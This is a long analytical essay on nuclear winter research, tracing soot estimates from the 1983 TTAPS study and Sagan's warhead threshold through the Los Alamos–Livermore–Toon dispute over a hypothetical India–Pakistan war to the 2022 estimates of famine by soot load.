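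The size of the attack was also easy to misread. Sagan described it as the burning of the centres of 100 major cities. Levi and Rothman calculated that the burned area equalled about a tenth of the urban area of some 1,000 cities. Those were nearly all the cities of more than 100,000 people in the developed world, and together they had more than 500 million inhabitants. Confining the burned area to 100 cities would mean burning about 240 square kilometres of dense centre in each, more than twice the area of the city of Paris. A war with a low total megatonnage could still be an attempt to destroy most of the urban population of the industrial countries.

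### A threshold counted in warheads

Sagan took the idea of a threshold from this case. He suggested that severe climatic effects would begin at around a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 high-yield explosions at ground level. In the policy half of the article, he gave a "crude threshold" of very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, so this threshold was about 3 to 11 per cent of their stock.

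Much of his policy argument relied on that number. A first strike against all the other side's land-based forces would need at least 2,200 warheads. That would be near or above the threshold, so the strike would be suicidal even if the victim never fired back. If a tenth of a 5,000-warhead arsenal survived to retaliate against cities, he thought those 500 warheads alone would be enough to cause a climatic catastrophe. He concluded that both arsenals had to shrink to a small percentage of their size.

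One of Sagan's footnotes gives the physical threshold as about 100 Tg of smoke injected into the troposphere more or less at once. Converting that mass into a number of warheads requires the whole fire calculation. With the inputs of the 100-megaton case, each warhead produces 0.135 Tg, so about 740 warheads reach the threshold. With the baseline inputs, each produces 0.014 Tg, so it would take about 7,000, if there were enough city centre to burn. The choice of fire parameters therefore changes the number of warheads needed by a factor of about ten, while Sagan's range of 500 to 2,000 spans a factor of four.

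He called the threshold very rough and warned that it applied only to something like the existing mix of warhead sizes. But a threshold stated in warheads is far more useful to a negotiator than one stated in teragrams, and its uncertainty is much harder to see.

### Twenty to 650 teragrams

In early 1983, before TTAPS appeared, the Pentagon asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, to assess the atmospheric effects of nuclear war. The council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985) took a war of 6,500 megatons as its baseline and estimated 180 Tg of smoke. This total is close to that of TTAPS, though the inputs behind the two differ considerably. In the table, the share of fuel that becomes smoke excludes smoke removed by early rain, and the TTAPS figures leave out smouldering fires.

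| | Area burned | Fuel burned | Share becoming smoke | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forests, TTAPS | 500,000 km² | 0.5 g/cm² | 3.2% | 81 Tg |
| Forests, Research Council | 250,000 km² | 0.4 g/cm² | 3% | 30 Tg |
| Cities, TTAPS | 240,000 km² | 1.9 g/cm² | 2.8% | 129 Tg |
| Cities, Research Council | 250,000 km² | 3 g/cm² | 2% | 150 Tg |

The Research Council estimated less than half as much forest smoke as TTAPS. For cities, it assumed over 50% more fuel than TTAPS did, but that a smaller share of it would become smoke. Its committee was not fully independent, since its 18 members included Turco and Toon, who had co-written the TTAPS paper.

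The committee also varied its assumptions. Levi and Rothman report that its estimates ran from 20 to 650 Tg, a wider range in absolute terms than their own 4 to 318 Tg. The committee's estimates ranged from a ninth of its 180 Tg baseline to less than four times that baseline. With the committee's absorbing area of 2 square metres per gram, the previous section's calculation gives about 15 per cent of direct sunlight blocked at 20 Tg, 76 per cent at 180 Tg and more than 99 per cent at 650 Tg.

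*Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, a chapter of the same report, explains why the lower part of the range matters most. Spread between 30° and 70° north, 180 Tg of smoke is more than enough to absorb almost all the sunlight, so halving the amount hardly changes the initial cooling. The ground begins to receive enough light to make a difference only when the smoke falls to about 40 or 50 Tg, and below that the cooling weakens rapidly. Errors between 50 and 650 Tg therefore mainly affect how long the cold lasts, while an error that lowers the estimate from 50 to 20 Tg affects whether there is a severe winter at all.

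The chapter also qualifies Sagan's idea of a threshold. It describes a steep slope at about half the smoke mass he gave. The simple models behind this description exaggerate how flat the response is above that level because they include no gaps in the smoke.

The committee was blunter about its uncertainty than TTAPS. It wrote in its summary that it "cannot subscribe with confidence to any specific quantitative conclusions" from existing calculations, and that the estimates could indicate only how serious the effects might be. Some reviewers of its drafts wanted it to state that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee refused, partly because readers might take a report without conclusions as a refutation of the theory, and partly because numbers help to show which factors matter most.

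Knox, a scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, circulated the summary to colleagues but thought it was still too confident about the fires. He wrote in his covering memo, *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study* (Knox, 1984), that the committee had played down the uncertainty in emissions from burning cities and forests. He thought this uncertainty might be larger than the uncertainty about what happened to the smoke in its first hours, and that readers would not learn this from the report.

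Two years later, Joyce Penner, also at Livermore, compared published estimates of every factor that determines the optical depth of the smoke (*Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies*, 1986). The estimates varied so much that a modeller could predict either comparatively minor effects on climate or massive ones, depending on which estimates they chose. A single run with published inputs therefore could not settle how large the effects would be, however good the climate model. This doesn't make the two outcomes equally likely, since each extreme requires several factors to push the result in the same direction.

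### Oceans, winds and rising smoke

Climate modellers meanwhile replaced the single column of air with three-dimensional models. Sagan wrote that half a dozen calculations had confirmed the TTAPS result, and he thanked Soviet colleagues for organising independent ones. The early three-dimensional models produced temperatures reasonably consistent with TTAPS, but Levi and Rothman point out that all of them began with about as much soot as TTAPS, or more. They tested the climate calculations while assuming the amount of soot from the fires. The Pentagon doubted that the Soviet work was independent. In a 1985 report to Congress, quoted by Scouras and colleagues, it complained that the Soviets had so far mirrored back America's technical analysis.

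Adding oceans generally reduced the cooling, as TTAPS had expected, and adding geography made it uneven. Modellers at Livermore injected about 150 Tg of smoke, the amount from city fires in the TTAPS baseline, at five points in North America, Europe and the Soviet Union. In July the ground under the smoke cooled by 30 to 35°C, while large areas elsewhere hardly changed. With a tenth as much smoke, only a few spots cooled, by a few degrees. That smaller amount is almost exactly what the 100-megaton attack would have produced with the baseline inputs. The model was crude, with only two layers for the whole troposphere, but its result suggests that the extra factor of ten in the inputs turned a minor disturbance into a severe winter.

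The height of the smoke also mattered. In one test with a one-dimensional model, the surface cooled by 32°C when the smoke was spread evenly up to 10 kilometres, and by 22°C when most of it stayed lower. Low smoke cools the ground less because the greenhouse gases above it still trap heat. *Smoke-Plume Distributions above Large-Scale Fires* (Haselman, Penner and Edwards, 1986) noted that even whether the temperature rises or falls depends on how the smoke is distributed with height.

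Other corrections made the predicted effects worse. TTAPS had assumed that rain would remove smoke from the troposphere within weeks, leaving only the dust aloft for long. Smoke lasted longer in models that let sunlight heat it. In the July simulation from the previous section, where ten times as much smoke survived after three weeks, part of it rose to between 15 and 25 kilometres, too high for rain to remove it. Some of the heated smoke also crossed into the Southern Hemisphere.

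The early estimates may have overstated how much smoke rain removed over the fires. TTAPS assumed that it removed a quarter to a half of urban smoke, and the Research Council assumed a half. *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988) describes five US Air Force simulations of the clouds above a burning city, in which rain usually removed less than 5 per cent of the smoke. If that is right, the Research Council's estimate of urban smoke should almost double.

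In *Smoke production from multiple nuclear explosions in nonurban areas*, Small and Bush (1985) found that smoke from forest and other fires outside cities, even at its seasonal peak, would be only a tenth of what was needed to dim the sun seriously. They estimated that 10 to 100 times less fuel would burn than earlier studies had. A later international assessment partly reversed this reduction, raising their fuel estimate by a factor of about ten.

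With these corrections, the models mostly predicted less severe peak cold over land in the first weeks than the original single-column model had, but they also predicted a longer disturbance that reached farther into the Southern Hemisphere. The same simulations could therefore reassure someone worried about frozen water supplies and alarm someone worried about next year's harvest.

### The reappraisal and the replies

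A milder forecast reached a wide audience in the summer of 1986, again in *Foreign Affairs*. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate modellers at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, had helped build some of the early three-dimensional simulations. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) argued that the cooling would be closer to an early autumn than to a winter, and that the most apocalyptic conclusions had become very improbable. They still expected a large nuclear war to cause serious environmental damage.

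The Air Force review supports the first part of that judgement. Muench and colleagues found that studies from 1984 onwards gave smaller effects on surface temperature than earlier studies did for the same amount of soot. They also thought it had become more certain that survivors far from the fighting would suffer for long periods.

In contrast, Turco (1986) wrote in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* that the newer models, properly compared, predicted temperature declines very similar to those of TTAPS, and that the theory had a much firmer scientific basis than ever before. His evidence included a 1985 study by Thompson himself. Turco cited drops of up to 35°C on land, but that figure is for the worst-affected places, while the TTAPS curves in Sagan's article showed averages over the interior of the northern continents. A model can match the TTAPS average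 in its coldest regions and still predict much milder cooling overall.

Turco also pointed to a growing source of soot. About 400 Tg of plastics were in use in the industrialised countries, and they burn with a black, sooty smoke. If production kept rising by 5 per cent a year, the stock would reach about 800 Tg by 2000. He calculated that in a war that year, smoke from plastics alone might give a global average optical depth between 0.1 and 1.2, and he wrote that this seemed to guarantee some effects like those of nuclear winter. But he also reported that the models showed great disturbance at an optical depth of about 0.2, which is twice the lower end of his range, so "guarantee" was too strong.

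Other critics objected to how the scientists had presented the theory. They had announced their findings at a public conference in Washington seven weeks before *Science* printed them, and much of the supporting detail was in a companion document that remained unpublished. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a sceptic's blog post, quotes two of the harshest verdicts. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" that he could remember. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". Rathjens knew the argument early on, since he was one of the people Sagan thanked for discussing or reviewing his article in draft.

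The charge of overstatement is weak against the baseline calculation. Air Force scientists who visited four research centres in March 1984 reported a unanimous view that the researchers had behaved very responsibly. Muench and colleagues recall their conclusion that the modellers had chosen middle values where data were scarce, and that one could legitimately argue for higher or lower ones. The TTAPS baseline inputs also fall within Levi and Rothman's ranges, except for the area of forest burned. The charge is much stronger against the 100-megaton case and the threshold in warheads, where several high inputs were used in a policy argument as though they were a best estimate.

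Politics made the numbers harder to discuss. Supporters of arms cuts cited the threshold. The Pentagon told Congress that possible climatic effects only strengthened the need to prevent nuclear war, and that the United States could not relax its deterrent in the hope that fear of a nuclear winter would restrain Moscow. Brian Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter: science and politics*, observed that people used the results to promote positions on nuclear policy, while most of the scientists involved tried to keep science and politics apart.

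The theory's defenders thought the question was settled by the end of the 1980s. *Nuclear Winter*, an article in *The Scientist*, cited a 1988 review by Turco and the Soviet scientist Georgy Golitsyn that reaffirmed the danger to countries outside the war, and a United Nations report that member states accepted that year without dissent. Another article in the magazine, *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, described the theory's return in a milder form that was far from a horror story. According to Scouras and colleagues, research on nuclear winter had almost stopped by the time the Cold War ended in 1991. It revived in 2007, when modellers studied a much smaller hypothetical war between India and Pakistan.

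## Why did three teams modelling the same India–Pakistan war disagree?

In the hypothetical war of 2007, India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons over the other's biggest cities. Each weapon is about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the hundred together have less than 0.03 per cent of the explosive yield of the world's arsenals. Three American teams have modelled this war. A group led by Brian Toon of the University of Colorado, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Michael Mills of NCAR finds more than a decade of cooling. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory finds a small disturbance that fades within five years. A third team, at Lawrence Livermore, finds serious cooling or almost none, depending on how much fuel the cities contain.

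All three teams started from the same weapons, but they did not all model fires in the same kind of city. Scenario uncertainty may therefore explain more of their disagreement than the shared weapons would suggest.

### Three chains from a hundred weapons

Toon's group estimated the soot without simulating the fires. It assumed that each bomb burns 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and estimated the fuel in that area from population density, using figures from rich countries and halving them for South Asia. It then multiplied this fuel by the share that burns and the soot each kilogram gives off, and assumed that rain removes 20 per cent of the soot on its way up, leaving about 5 Tg of soot. Robock and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, put this soot into a climate model and got the 1.25°C of cooling mentioned earlier. In the model, the effects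 lasted for years because strong subtropical sunlight lifted the smoke high into the stratosphere.

Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, repeated the calculation with a model that also simulated ozone chemistry, ocean currents and sea ice. They placed the 5 Tg of soot between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres above India and Pakistan. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020), a side-by-side comparison by a retired atmospheric scientist, traces those heights to a simulation of the wartime fire at Hamburg and to a 2001 forest fire in Alberta, Canada. In the simulation by Mills and colleagues, 60 to 70 per cent of the soot reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. The mass there then took 8.7 years to fall by a factor of e (to about 37 per cent of its starting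 value), compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. Average surface temperatures fell to their lowest in a thousand years, and populated regions lost 20 to 50 per cent of their ozone.

The Los Alamos team simulated much of what Toon's group had assumed. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) used HIGRAD-FIRETEC, a detailed model of burning and airflow, to simulate a fireball, the fires it lit and the smoke above them. The team set the fire in a generic suburb based on Atlanta, Georgia, for which it had data on buildings and vegetation. Hess adds that a weapons laboratory was reluctant to choose a foreign city as a target. A hundred such fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but most of it stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78 per cent within two months. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. Significant effects on surface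 temperature were strongest in the far north and ended within five years.

In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman and colleagues at Livermore modelled the smoke plumes but not the fires beneath them. They specified how much heat, water vapour and soot left the ground, with 5 Tg of soot in all, and used a standard weather model to find how high the soot rose. They then simulated its effects with the US Department of Energy's climate model. Soot from intense city fires reached about 15 kilometres. ZME Science, a popular science site, reports that this case cooled the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires confined to suburbs had little or no effect on climate. Even in the more severe case, the disturbance lasted only about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work.

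| | Toon, Robock and Mills | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soot | 5 Tg after early rain | 3.7 Tg emitted | 5 Tg emitted |
| Initial height | 9–13.5 km, set in advance | Mostly below 9 km | About 15 km from intense city fires, much lower from weak ones |
| Global cooling | About 1.25°C | Much smaller | 1–1.5°C from dense cities, little or none from suburbs |
| Duration | More than a decade | Up to 5 years | About 4 years |

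### Running one climate model on both soot estimates

Los Alamos and Mills used the same climate model, NCAR's Community Earth System Model. When Los Alamos ran it with the 5 Tg of soot that Mills had used, the results resembled the earlier predictions. The amount of soot took 8.4 years to fall by a factor of e, close to the 8.7 years in Mills's own runs. With Los Alamos's own soot input, it took 4.2 years. So almost all of the disagreement between these two teams arises before the climate calculation begins.

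That agreement does not show that the climate model is right, because both teams made the same simplifications. They kept the soot particles the same size, although real ones collide and stick together, and they left out the organic matter in smoke. The Livermore team included organic matter and found that the disturbance faded much sooner, even when 5 Tg of soot rose high. Livermore and Toon's group roughly agree on how much intense city fires would cool the climate but disagree on how long the cooling would last, largely because of what happens to the soot once it is aloft.

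### Splitting the gap by stage

The 25-fold gap usually cited, between 5 and 0.2 Tg of soot, shrinks when both figures refer to soot at the same height. Accounts of the dispute also give a third figure, 3.2 Tg emitted, which seems to conflict with the 3.7 Tg that Los Alamos reported in 2018.

The emission figures differ because Los Alamos simulated two versions of the fire. In one, rubble from the blast hindered burning, and the fire emitted 3.16 Tg, of which 0.196 Tg rose above about 12 kilometres. In the other, without rubble, the fire burned more fiercely and emitted 3.7 Tg. The team used this second version for its main climate runs.

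Mills's 5 Tg, by contrast, includes soot that starts well below 12 kilometres. Mills gave every kilogram of air the same amount of soot in a layer extending from a pressure of 300 hectopascals up to 150. A height of 12 kilometres corresponds to about 200 hectopascals, so a third of the layer's air lies above it, along with a third of the soot, or 1.67 Tg. The gap for soot above 12 kilometres is therefore a factor of about 8.5.

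The 12-kilometre mark is useful because it allows a comparison before sunlight and rain have had weeks to act on the soot. It is below the stratosphere, which begins at 16 to 19 kilometres over India and Pakistan, but soot can still rise from there. In climate simulations by Toon's group, smoke released 3.5 to 7 kilometres below the stratosphere eventually entered it.

To split the gap among the stages, we also need the amount of soot emitted and the amount produced per kilogram of fuel burned. Mills's 5 Tg is the soot left after rain removed 20 per cent, so the fires emitted 6.25 Tg. The National Academies committee reports that Toon's group has used an average of 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel burned, while Los Alamos assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, which the committee treats as equivalent to 1,000 grams per kilogram. Dividing the emitted soot by these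 rates gives a rough figure for the fuel burned.

| Stage | Toon, Robock and Mills | Los Alamos, with rubble | Los Alamos relative to Mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned | About 310 Tg | About 3.2 Tg | 99 times less |
| Soot per kilogram burned | 20 g | 1,000 g | 50 times more |
| Soot emitted | 6.25 Tg | 3.16 Tg | 2 times less |
| Share starting above 12 km | 27% | 6.2% | 4.3 times less |
| Soot starting above 12 km | 1.67 Tg | 0.196 Tg | 8.5 times less |

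The teams differ more about how much soot rises than about how much the fires emit. On the log scale used earlier for outer-city smoke, differences in emission account for 32 per cent of the 8.5-fold gap and differences in lofting for 68 per cent. Using the popular comparison of 5 with 0.2 Tg instead raises lofting's share to 79 per cent.

The emission totals are close only because two much larger differences nearly cancel. Los Alamos modelled about a hundredth as much fuel burning, but with fifty times as large a share of it becoming soot. If Los Alamos had used 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, only about 0.004 Tg of soot would have started above 12 kilometres. The National Academies committee likewise concludes that, with measured soot rates, the war Los Alamos modelled would have had a negligible effect on the global climate.

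Toon's rate may also be too high. A recent compilation recommends 7.7 grams of soot per kilogram for burning structures, which would reduce Mills's 5 Tg to 1.9 Tg. Burning oil gives off far more, 39 to 53 grams per kilogram in measurements after the Deepwater Horizon spill, so a city with large fuel stores could emit more soot per kilogram than buildings alone.

### The exchange of 2019

Robock, Toon and their colleague Charles Bardeen published a comment on the Los Alamos study in 2019, mainly criticising its treatment of fuel. They calculated that the Atlanta suburb held 0.14 or 0.91 grams of fuel per square centimetre, depending on the area counted. Evidence from the Second World War suggests that a firestorm needs about 4. By Toon's estimates, each of the hundred urban areas in the scenario held more than ten times as much fuel as the suburb.

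*Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (Reisner and colleagues, 2019) reported new simulations. Raising the fuel loading from 1 to 4 g/cm² roughly doubled the soot, and raising it to about 72 g/cm² increased the soot only about sixfold. The paper attributed this weak response to a shortage of oxygen, since an intense fire uses up air faster than the surroundings can replace it. In the run with the most fuel, 1.5 Tg of soot rose above 12 kilometres, almost as much as Mills had placed there. But that run assumed all the burned fuel became soot. If each kilogram of burned fuel produced 20 grams of soot, only about 0.03 Tg would rise that high.

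Surveys of buildings suggest that Toon's fuel loadings are high. Spread over 13 square kilometres per bomb, the 310 Tg in the table comes to about 240 kilograms per square metre of ground (24 g/cm²). Homes surveyed in the Indian city of Kanpur in the early 1990s held an average of 30 kilograms per square metre of floor, including the combustible parts of the structure. Such homes would reach 240 kilograms only if they were eight storeys high and covered all the ground. Offices in Kanpur held less, and those in Islamabad about the same. But the surveys leave out factories, warehouses and vehicles, and one storeroom in Kanpur held 134 kilograms per square metre, so some districts could come much closer to Toon's figure.

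The same surveys are evidence against using the Atlanta suburb as a stand-in for a dense South Asian district. Three-storey homes with average contents for Kanpur would reach the firestorm threshold if they covered about 45 per cent of the ground. A plausible fuel loading for such a district therefore lies between the two teams' original assumptions.

Robock's group also objected that Los Alamos had not simulated a firestorm, which they considered the worst case. The Los Alamos team agreed that the fire in its original simulation was not a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete. The team thought the blast would knock these buildings down and the rubble would cut off air to the fires, leaving a ring of flame around a smouldering centre. According to Hess, later Los Alamos simulations of 100-kiloton explosions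 over Los Angeles and Chicago did not produce a firestorm either.

Part of this argument is weak, because concrete buildings should survive closer to the explosion than wooden ones. According to the National Academies committee, wood-framed buildings collapse at blast pressures of about 34 kilopascals, while reinforced concrete buildings suffer severe damage at 41 to 62. The Los Alamos team argues more convincingly that concrete does not burn, although the contents of concrete buildings do. The committee also thinks it unlikely that every detonation would start a mass fire, an assumption made in many climate studies.

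A firestorm would not necessarily have closed the gap either. Reisner's team described its run with 72 g/cm² of fuel as clearly a firestorm, with winds of nearly 180 metres per second. Yet only 6.4 per cent of the soot in that run rose above 12 kilometres, compared with 6.2 per cent in the rubble version of the original suburban fire.

The teams also disagreed about wind, though this mattered less. Robock's group thought Los Alamos had assumed winds too strong for a firestorm. Los Alamos replied that the surface wind in its model was 2.4 metres per second, below the commonly cited limit of 3.6. That answers the objection about the limit, but a plume also has to rise through the faster winds above the surface, which can tilt and dilute it.

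The criticism about moisture was more damaging. Los Alamos had simulated a dry atmosphere, so its plume got no extra heat from condensing water vapour. Reisner's team accepted that this needed more research, but pointed out that rain from the condensation might remove more than the 20 per cent of soot Mills had assumed.

Los Alamos had simulated only 40 minutes of burning, whereas the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg lasted for hours. Reisner's team defended the short run by arguing that paper and other thin materials burn quickly and produce most of the soot that can reach great heights. Heavier items such as furniture burn or smoulder later, when the plume is weaker. This argument fits the wartime record poorly, because the Hamburg fire was most intense two to three hours after the bombing and Hiroshima followed a similar timeline. The run with 72 g/cm² of fuel also left most of it unburned,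 with only 2 or 3 per cent consumed by the end if the fire covered 13 square kilometres.

The last defence from Reisner's team at Los Alamos was that its estimate was an upper bound because it assumed all the burned fuel became soot. The team thought this assumption overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. The assumption does give an upper bound on the soot from each kilogram burned, but the final mass also depends on how much fuel burns and how high the soot rises, and the team's choices on both lowered the estimate.

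### How high does the smoke rise?

Lofting explains most of the matched gap, so research on plumes since 2019 is especially useful. Two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, who belonged to none of the three teams, calculated how hot a plume must be to reach the tropical stratosphere without help from condensation. One kilometre above the ground, it must be at least 60°C warmer than the surrounding air. The plume from a fire only a kilometre in radius must be about 300°C warmer, because it is narrow and quickly mixes with cooler air. In the scientists' simulations, city fires produced plumes only about 20 to 30°C warmer than the surrounding air.

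They then recreated the atmosphere Los Alamos had used and placed a fire of similar size and heat in it. In dry air the soot collected at about 5 kilometres. At 70 per cent relative humidity it rose to 12 kilometres, the base of the stratosphere in that atmosphere. Any humidity above 50 per cent was enough, while at 20 per cent or less the plume behaved much as it did in dry air.

This strongly supports Robock's criticism of the dry simulation, but it is weaker support for the 5 Tg figure, because soot in the Berkeley simulations could not wash out in rain, however wet the cloud became. South Asian weather also matters. The Mills and Los Alamos simulations both started the war on 1 January, in the dry season over most of the region. Mills also tried a mid-May start and found little difference in the climate effects, but he had fixed the height of the soot in advance, so a wetter season could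 not change how high the fires lifted it.

A group that included Toon and Bardeen tested other kinds of weather, using a weather model coupled to a model of spreading fire. In dry air, a fire 2 kilometres in radius sent 14.5 per cent of its smoke above 9 kilometres and 0.5 per cent above 12 kilometres. At 75 per cent humidity, it sent 45 per cent above 9 kilometres and 13.6 per cent above 12. When the wind above the lowest layer of air increased from 2.5 to 5 metres per second, the share above 9 kilometres fell from about 12 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The stronger wind reduced lofting much less for a fire with twice the radius.

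These results support Toon's side on moisture but not the heights Mills assumed. Mills put all the soot that survived the rain above 9 kilometres, but even in the most humid case, less than half of the smoke rose that high. The 13.6 per cent above 12 kilometres is about twice Los Alamos's share and half of Mills's. The simulated fires burned logging debris at 1.3 g/cm², which is too little fuel for a firestorm, so a dense city might send up a larger share. On the other hand, the model did not include rain removing smoke from the air, which would reduce the share.

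Wildfires provide a check from outside the dispute. *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights*, from Germany's Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes a 2025 simulation of smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–2020. When it included the heat and moisture from the fires, the simulation reproduced the complex, high-reaching plumes that satellites had observed. In related simulations, a fire storm cloud formed abruptly once the fire gave off more than 50 kilowatts of heat per square metre. The Berkeley scientists estimated about 40 kilowatts per square metre for the Los Alamos fire.

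The exact threshold will vary with the weather, but a threshold of this kind makes the stages of the chain depend on each other. More fuel produces more soot, and it may also give the fire enough heat to send the soot much higher. Livermore's contrast between suburbs and dense cities depends on this link between fuel and height. An error in fuel loading can therefore affect both emission and lofting, and treating the two as separate stages attributes some of the error's effect to lofting.

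In August 2017, smoke from wildfires in British Columbia entered the stratosphere through thunderclouds that the fires created. Satellite measurements showed it rising from 12 to 22 kilometres within a few weeks. *Pyrocumulonimbus Events over British Columbia in 2017* reports that the smoke remained visible in the lower stratosphere for about 8 to 10 months. Robock's group cited this event as evidence that moist plumes can reach the stratosphere and that sunlight can lift the smoke further, and it supports both claims well.

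The 2017 smoke from British Columbia provides much less evidence about the mass of soot. Estimates of the smoke range from 0.2 to 0.5 Tg, and one set of simulations put its black carbon content at about 2 per cent. That implies 0.004 to 0.01 Tg of soot, at least 500 times less than Mills used. The stratosphere also begins several kilometres lower over British Columbia than over India. In *Organic Vapor Condensation in Pyro-cumulonimbus Outflow Explains Large Stratospheric Smoke Mass Injection*, Dubey and colleagues at Los Alamos (2021) noted that there was more smoke than the fuel on the ground seemed to allow, and proposed that organic vapours had condensed onto the particles as they rose. If so, the mass in the stratosphere would overstate how well the fire lifted particles from the ground. Modellers' conclusions about the 2017 smoke also depend strongly on which climate model they use.

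Nobody measured the soot from the wartime fires, which would otherwise be the best evidence. Los Alamos cites an estimate of 0.02 Tg for Hiroshima and notes that its own simulation produced more, 0.037 Tg per bomb. Toon's 6.25 Tg is about 0.06 Tg per bomb, three times the Hiroshima estimate, but Toon assumes that the cities held more fuel than Hiroshima did. The Hiroshima estimate seems to have been calculated from the city's fuel, since 10 g/cm² over the burned area, at 20 grams of soot per kilogram, gives 0.023 Tg. Another estimate puts the fuel at only about 4 g/cm², which would give 0.009 Tg. Agreement with the Hiroshima estimate is therefore weak support for any model. The bombing of Hiroshima does show that a 15-kiloton bomb can start a firestorm in a mostly wooden city, but the Nagasaki bomb did not start one.

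### Do agreeing papers count as separate evidence?

Many more papers predict severe effects from this war than mild ones. Rutgers University's *Climate Impacts of 5 Tg Black Carbon Injections In the Published Literature* lists at least seven climate studies from 2007 to 2019 that used 5 Tg of soot. Toon, Robock or both co-wrote several. The list even includes the 2018 Los Alamos paper, because of its test run with Mills's soot.

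Like the early three-dimensional models, these studies simulate how a given mass of soot would affect the climate, so their agreement is not evidence that the war would produce 5 Tg of soot.

Extra studies add less information when they share errors. Suppose seven studies each estimate a quantity to within a factor of 3. If their errors are independent, their average on a log scale is accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, that factor rises to 2.3, and the seven studies provide less information than two independent ones would. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the seven provide only as much information as one study.

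Repeated runs of one model are even weaker evidence. UCAR's *Regional nuclear war would have global reach*, a news item from the consortium that manages NCAR, describes seven simulations in the Mills study, some with the war and some without. Runs of the same case differed only in their starting weather, so comparing them cannot reveal a mistake in the fuel estimate or the treatment of soot particles.

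The evidence is more varied for the climate stage. European researchers have simulated the effects of the 5 Tg of soot with a different climate model. A University of Exeter group used the UK Earth System Model to simulate a regional war on the border between Ukraine and Russia, and found that the Northern Hemisphere would cool by about 1°C in the first year and that the effects would last about six years. This supports the claim that soot high in the atmosphere can disrupt the climate for years, although it isn't evidence about fires in South Asia. Livermore's climate model is a less independent check than it appears, because the Energy Department developed it from NCAR's.

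The studies on the sceptical side also overlap. Much the same team wrote the 2018 Los Alamos study and the 2019 reply, using the same fire model and soot assumption, so the two papers count as roughly one piece of evidence about fires.

Wagman's team at Livermore estimated plume height independently of Toon's group, but used the group's figure of 5 Tg of soot and, like Toon, based the fires on Hiroshima and Hamburg. The team acknowledged that treating all hundred attacks as Hiroshima-like firestorms was a worst case. The Livermore result therefore supports the claim that intense city fires could loft soot high enough to cool the climate, but it doesn't show that a hundred such fires would occur or would emit 5 Tg. The Berkeley calculation adds more evidence on lofting than another climate run with 5 Tg would, because the Berkeley team calculated plume height instead of taking it from either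 side.

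## How much can be said about the whole chain, from war to famine?

Researchers who study harvests and deaths after a nuclear war rarely take a side in the dispute over how high the smoke rises. They start with a fixed mass of soot already in the upper atmosphere, a figure taken from another team's model, and calculate how harvests would change and how many people would go hungry. Their results apply only if that much soot gets there.

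### Famine by the teragram

Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, led the best-known study of this kind, published in *Nature Food* in August 2022. Her co-authors included Robock, Toon and Bardeen. The team used climate simulations for six soot loads from 5 to 150 Tg. They fed the temperature, rain and sunlight from each simulation into a crop model to estimate yields of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and used a fishery model to estimate the catch at sea. They converted the results into calories and calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war.

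| Soot | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | Change in the world's food calories | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million | +13.5% | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kt | 52 million | −5.7% | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kt | 97 million | −17.4% | 1.43 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kt | 127 million | −28.1% | 2.08 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kt | 164 million | −36.7% | 2.51 billion |
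| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million | −77.1% | 5.34 billion |

The last column assumes that each country gives as many of its people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, roughly what an underweight person needs to keep working, and gives the others nothing. It also assumes that international food trade has stopped, that people ate all stored food in the first year, and that people get half of the grain farmers would have fed to animals while livestock get the rest.

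At 5 Tg these assumptions matter more than the soot. Crop production falls by 7 per cent, but the diverted animal feed more than makes up for it, so the world has more food for people than it had in 2010. The 255 million people without food presumably live mostly in countries that rely on imports, which are assumed to stop. Xia's team also calculated that if trade had stopped in 2010, with normal harvests and no war, about 5 per cent of the population, or some 350 million people, would have gone without food.

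The larger soot loads cut the food supply, though how people respond still matters a great deal. If countries shared food equally, households wasted none and people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even at 47 Tg, the load for which the table lists 2.5 billion people without food. At 150 Tg, none of these measures comes close to feeding everyone. Eating all the food that households now waste, for example, would only reduce the number without food from 5.34 to 5.08 billion.

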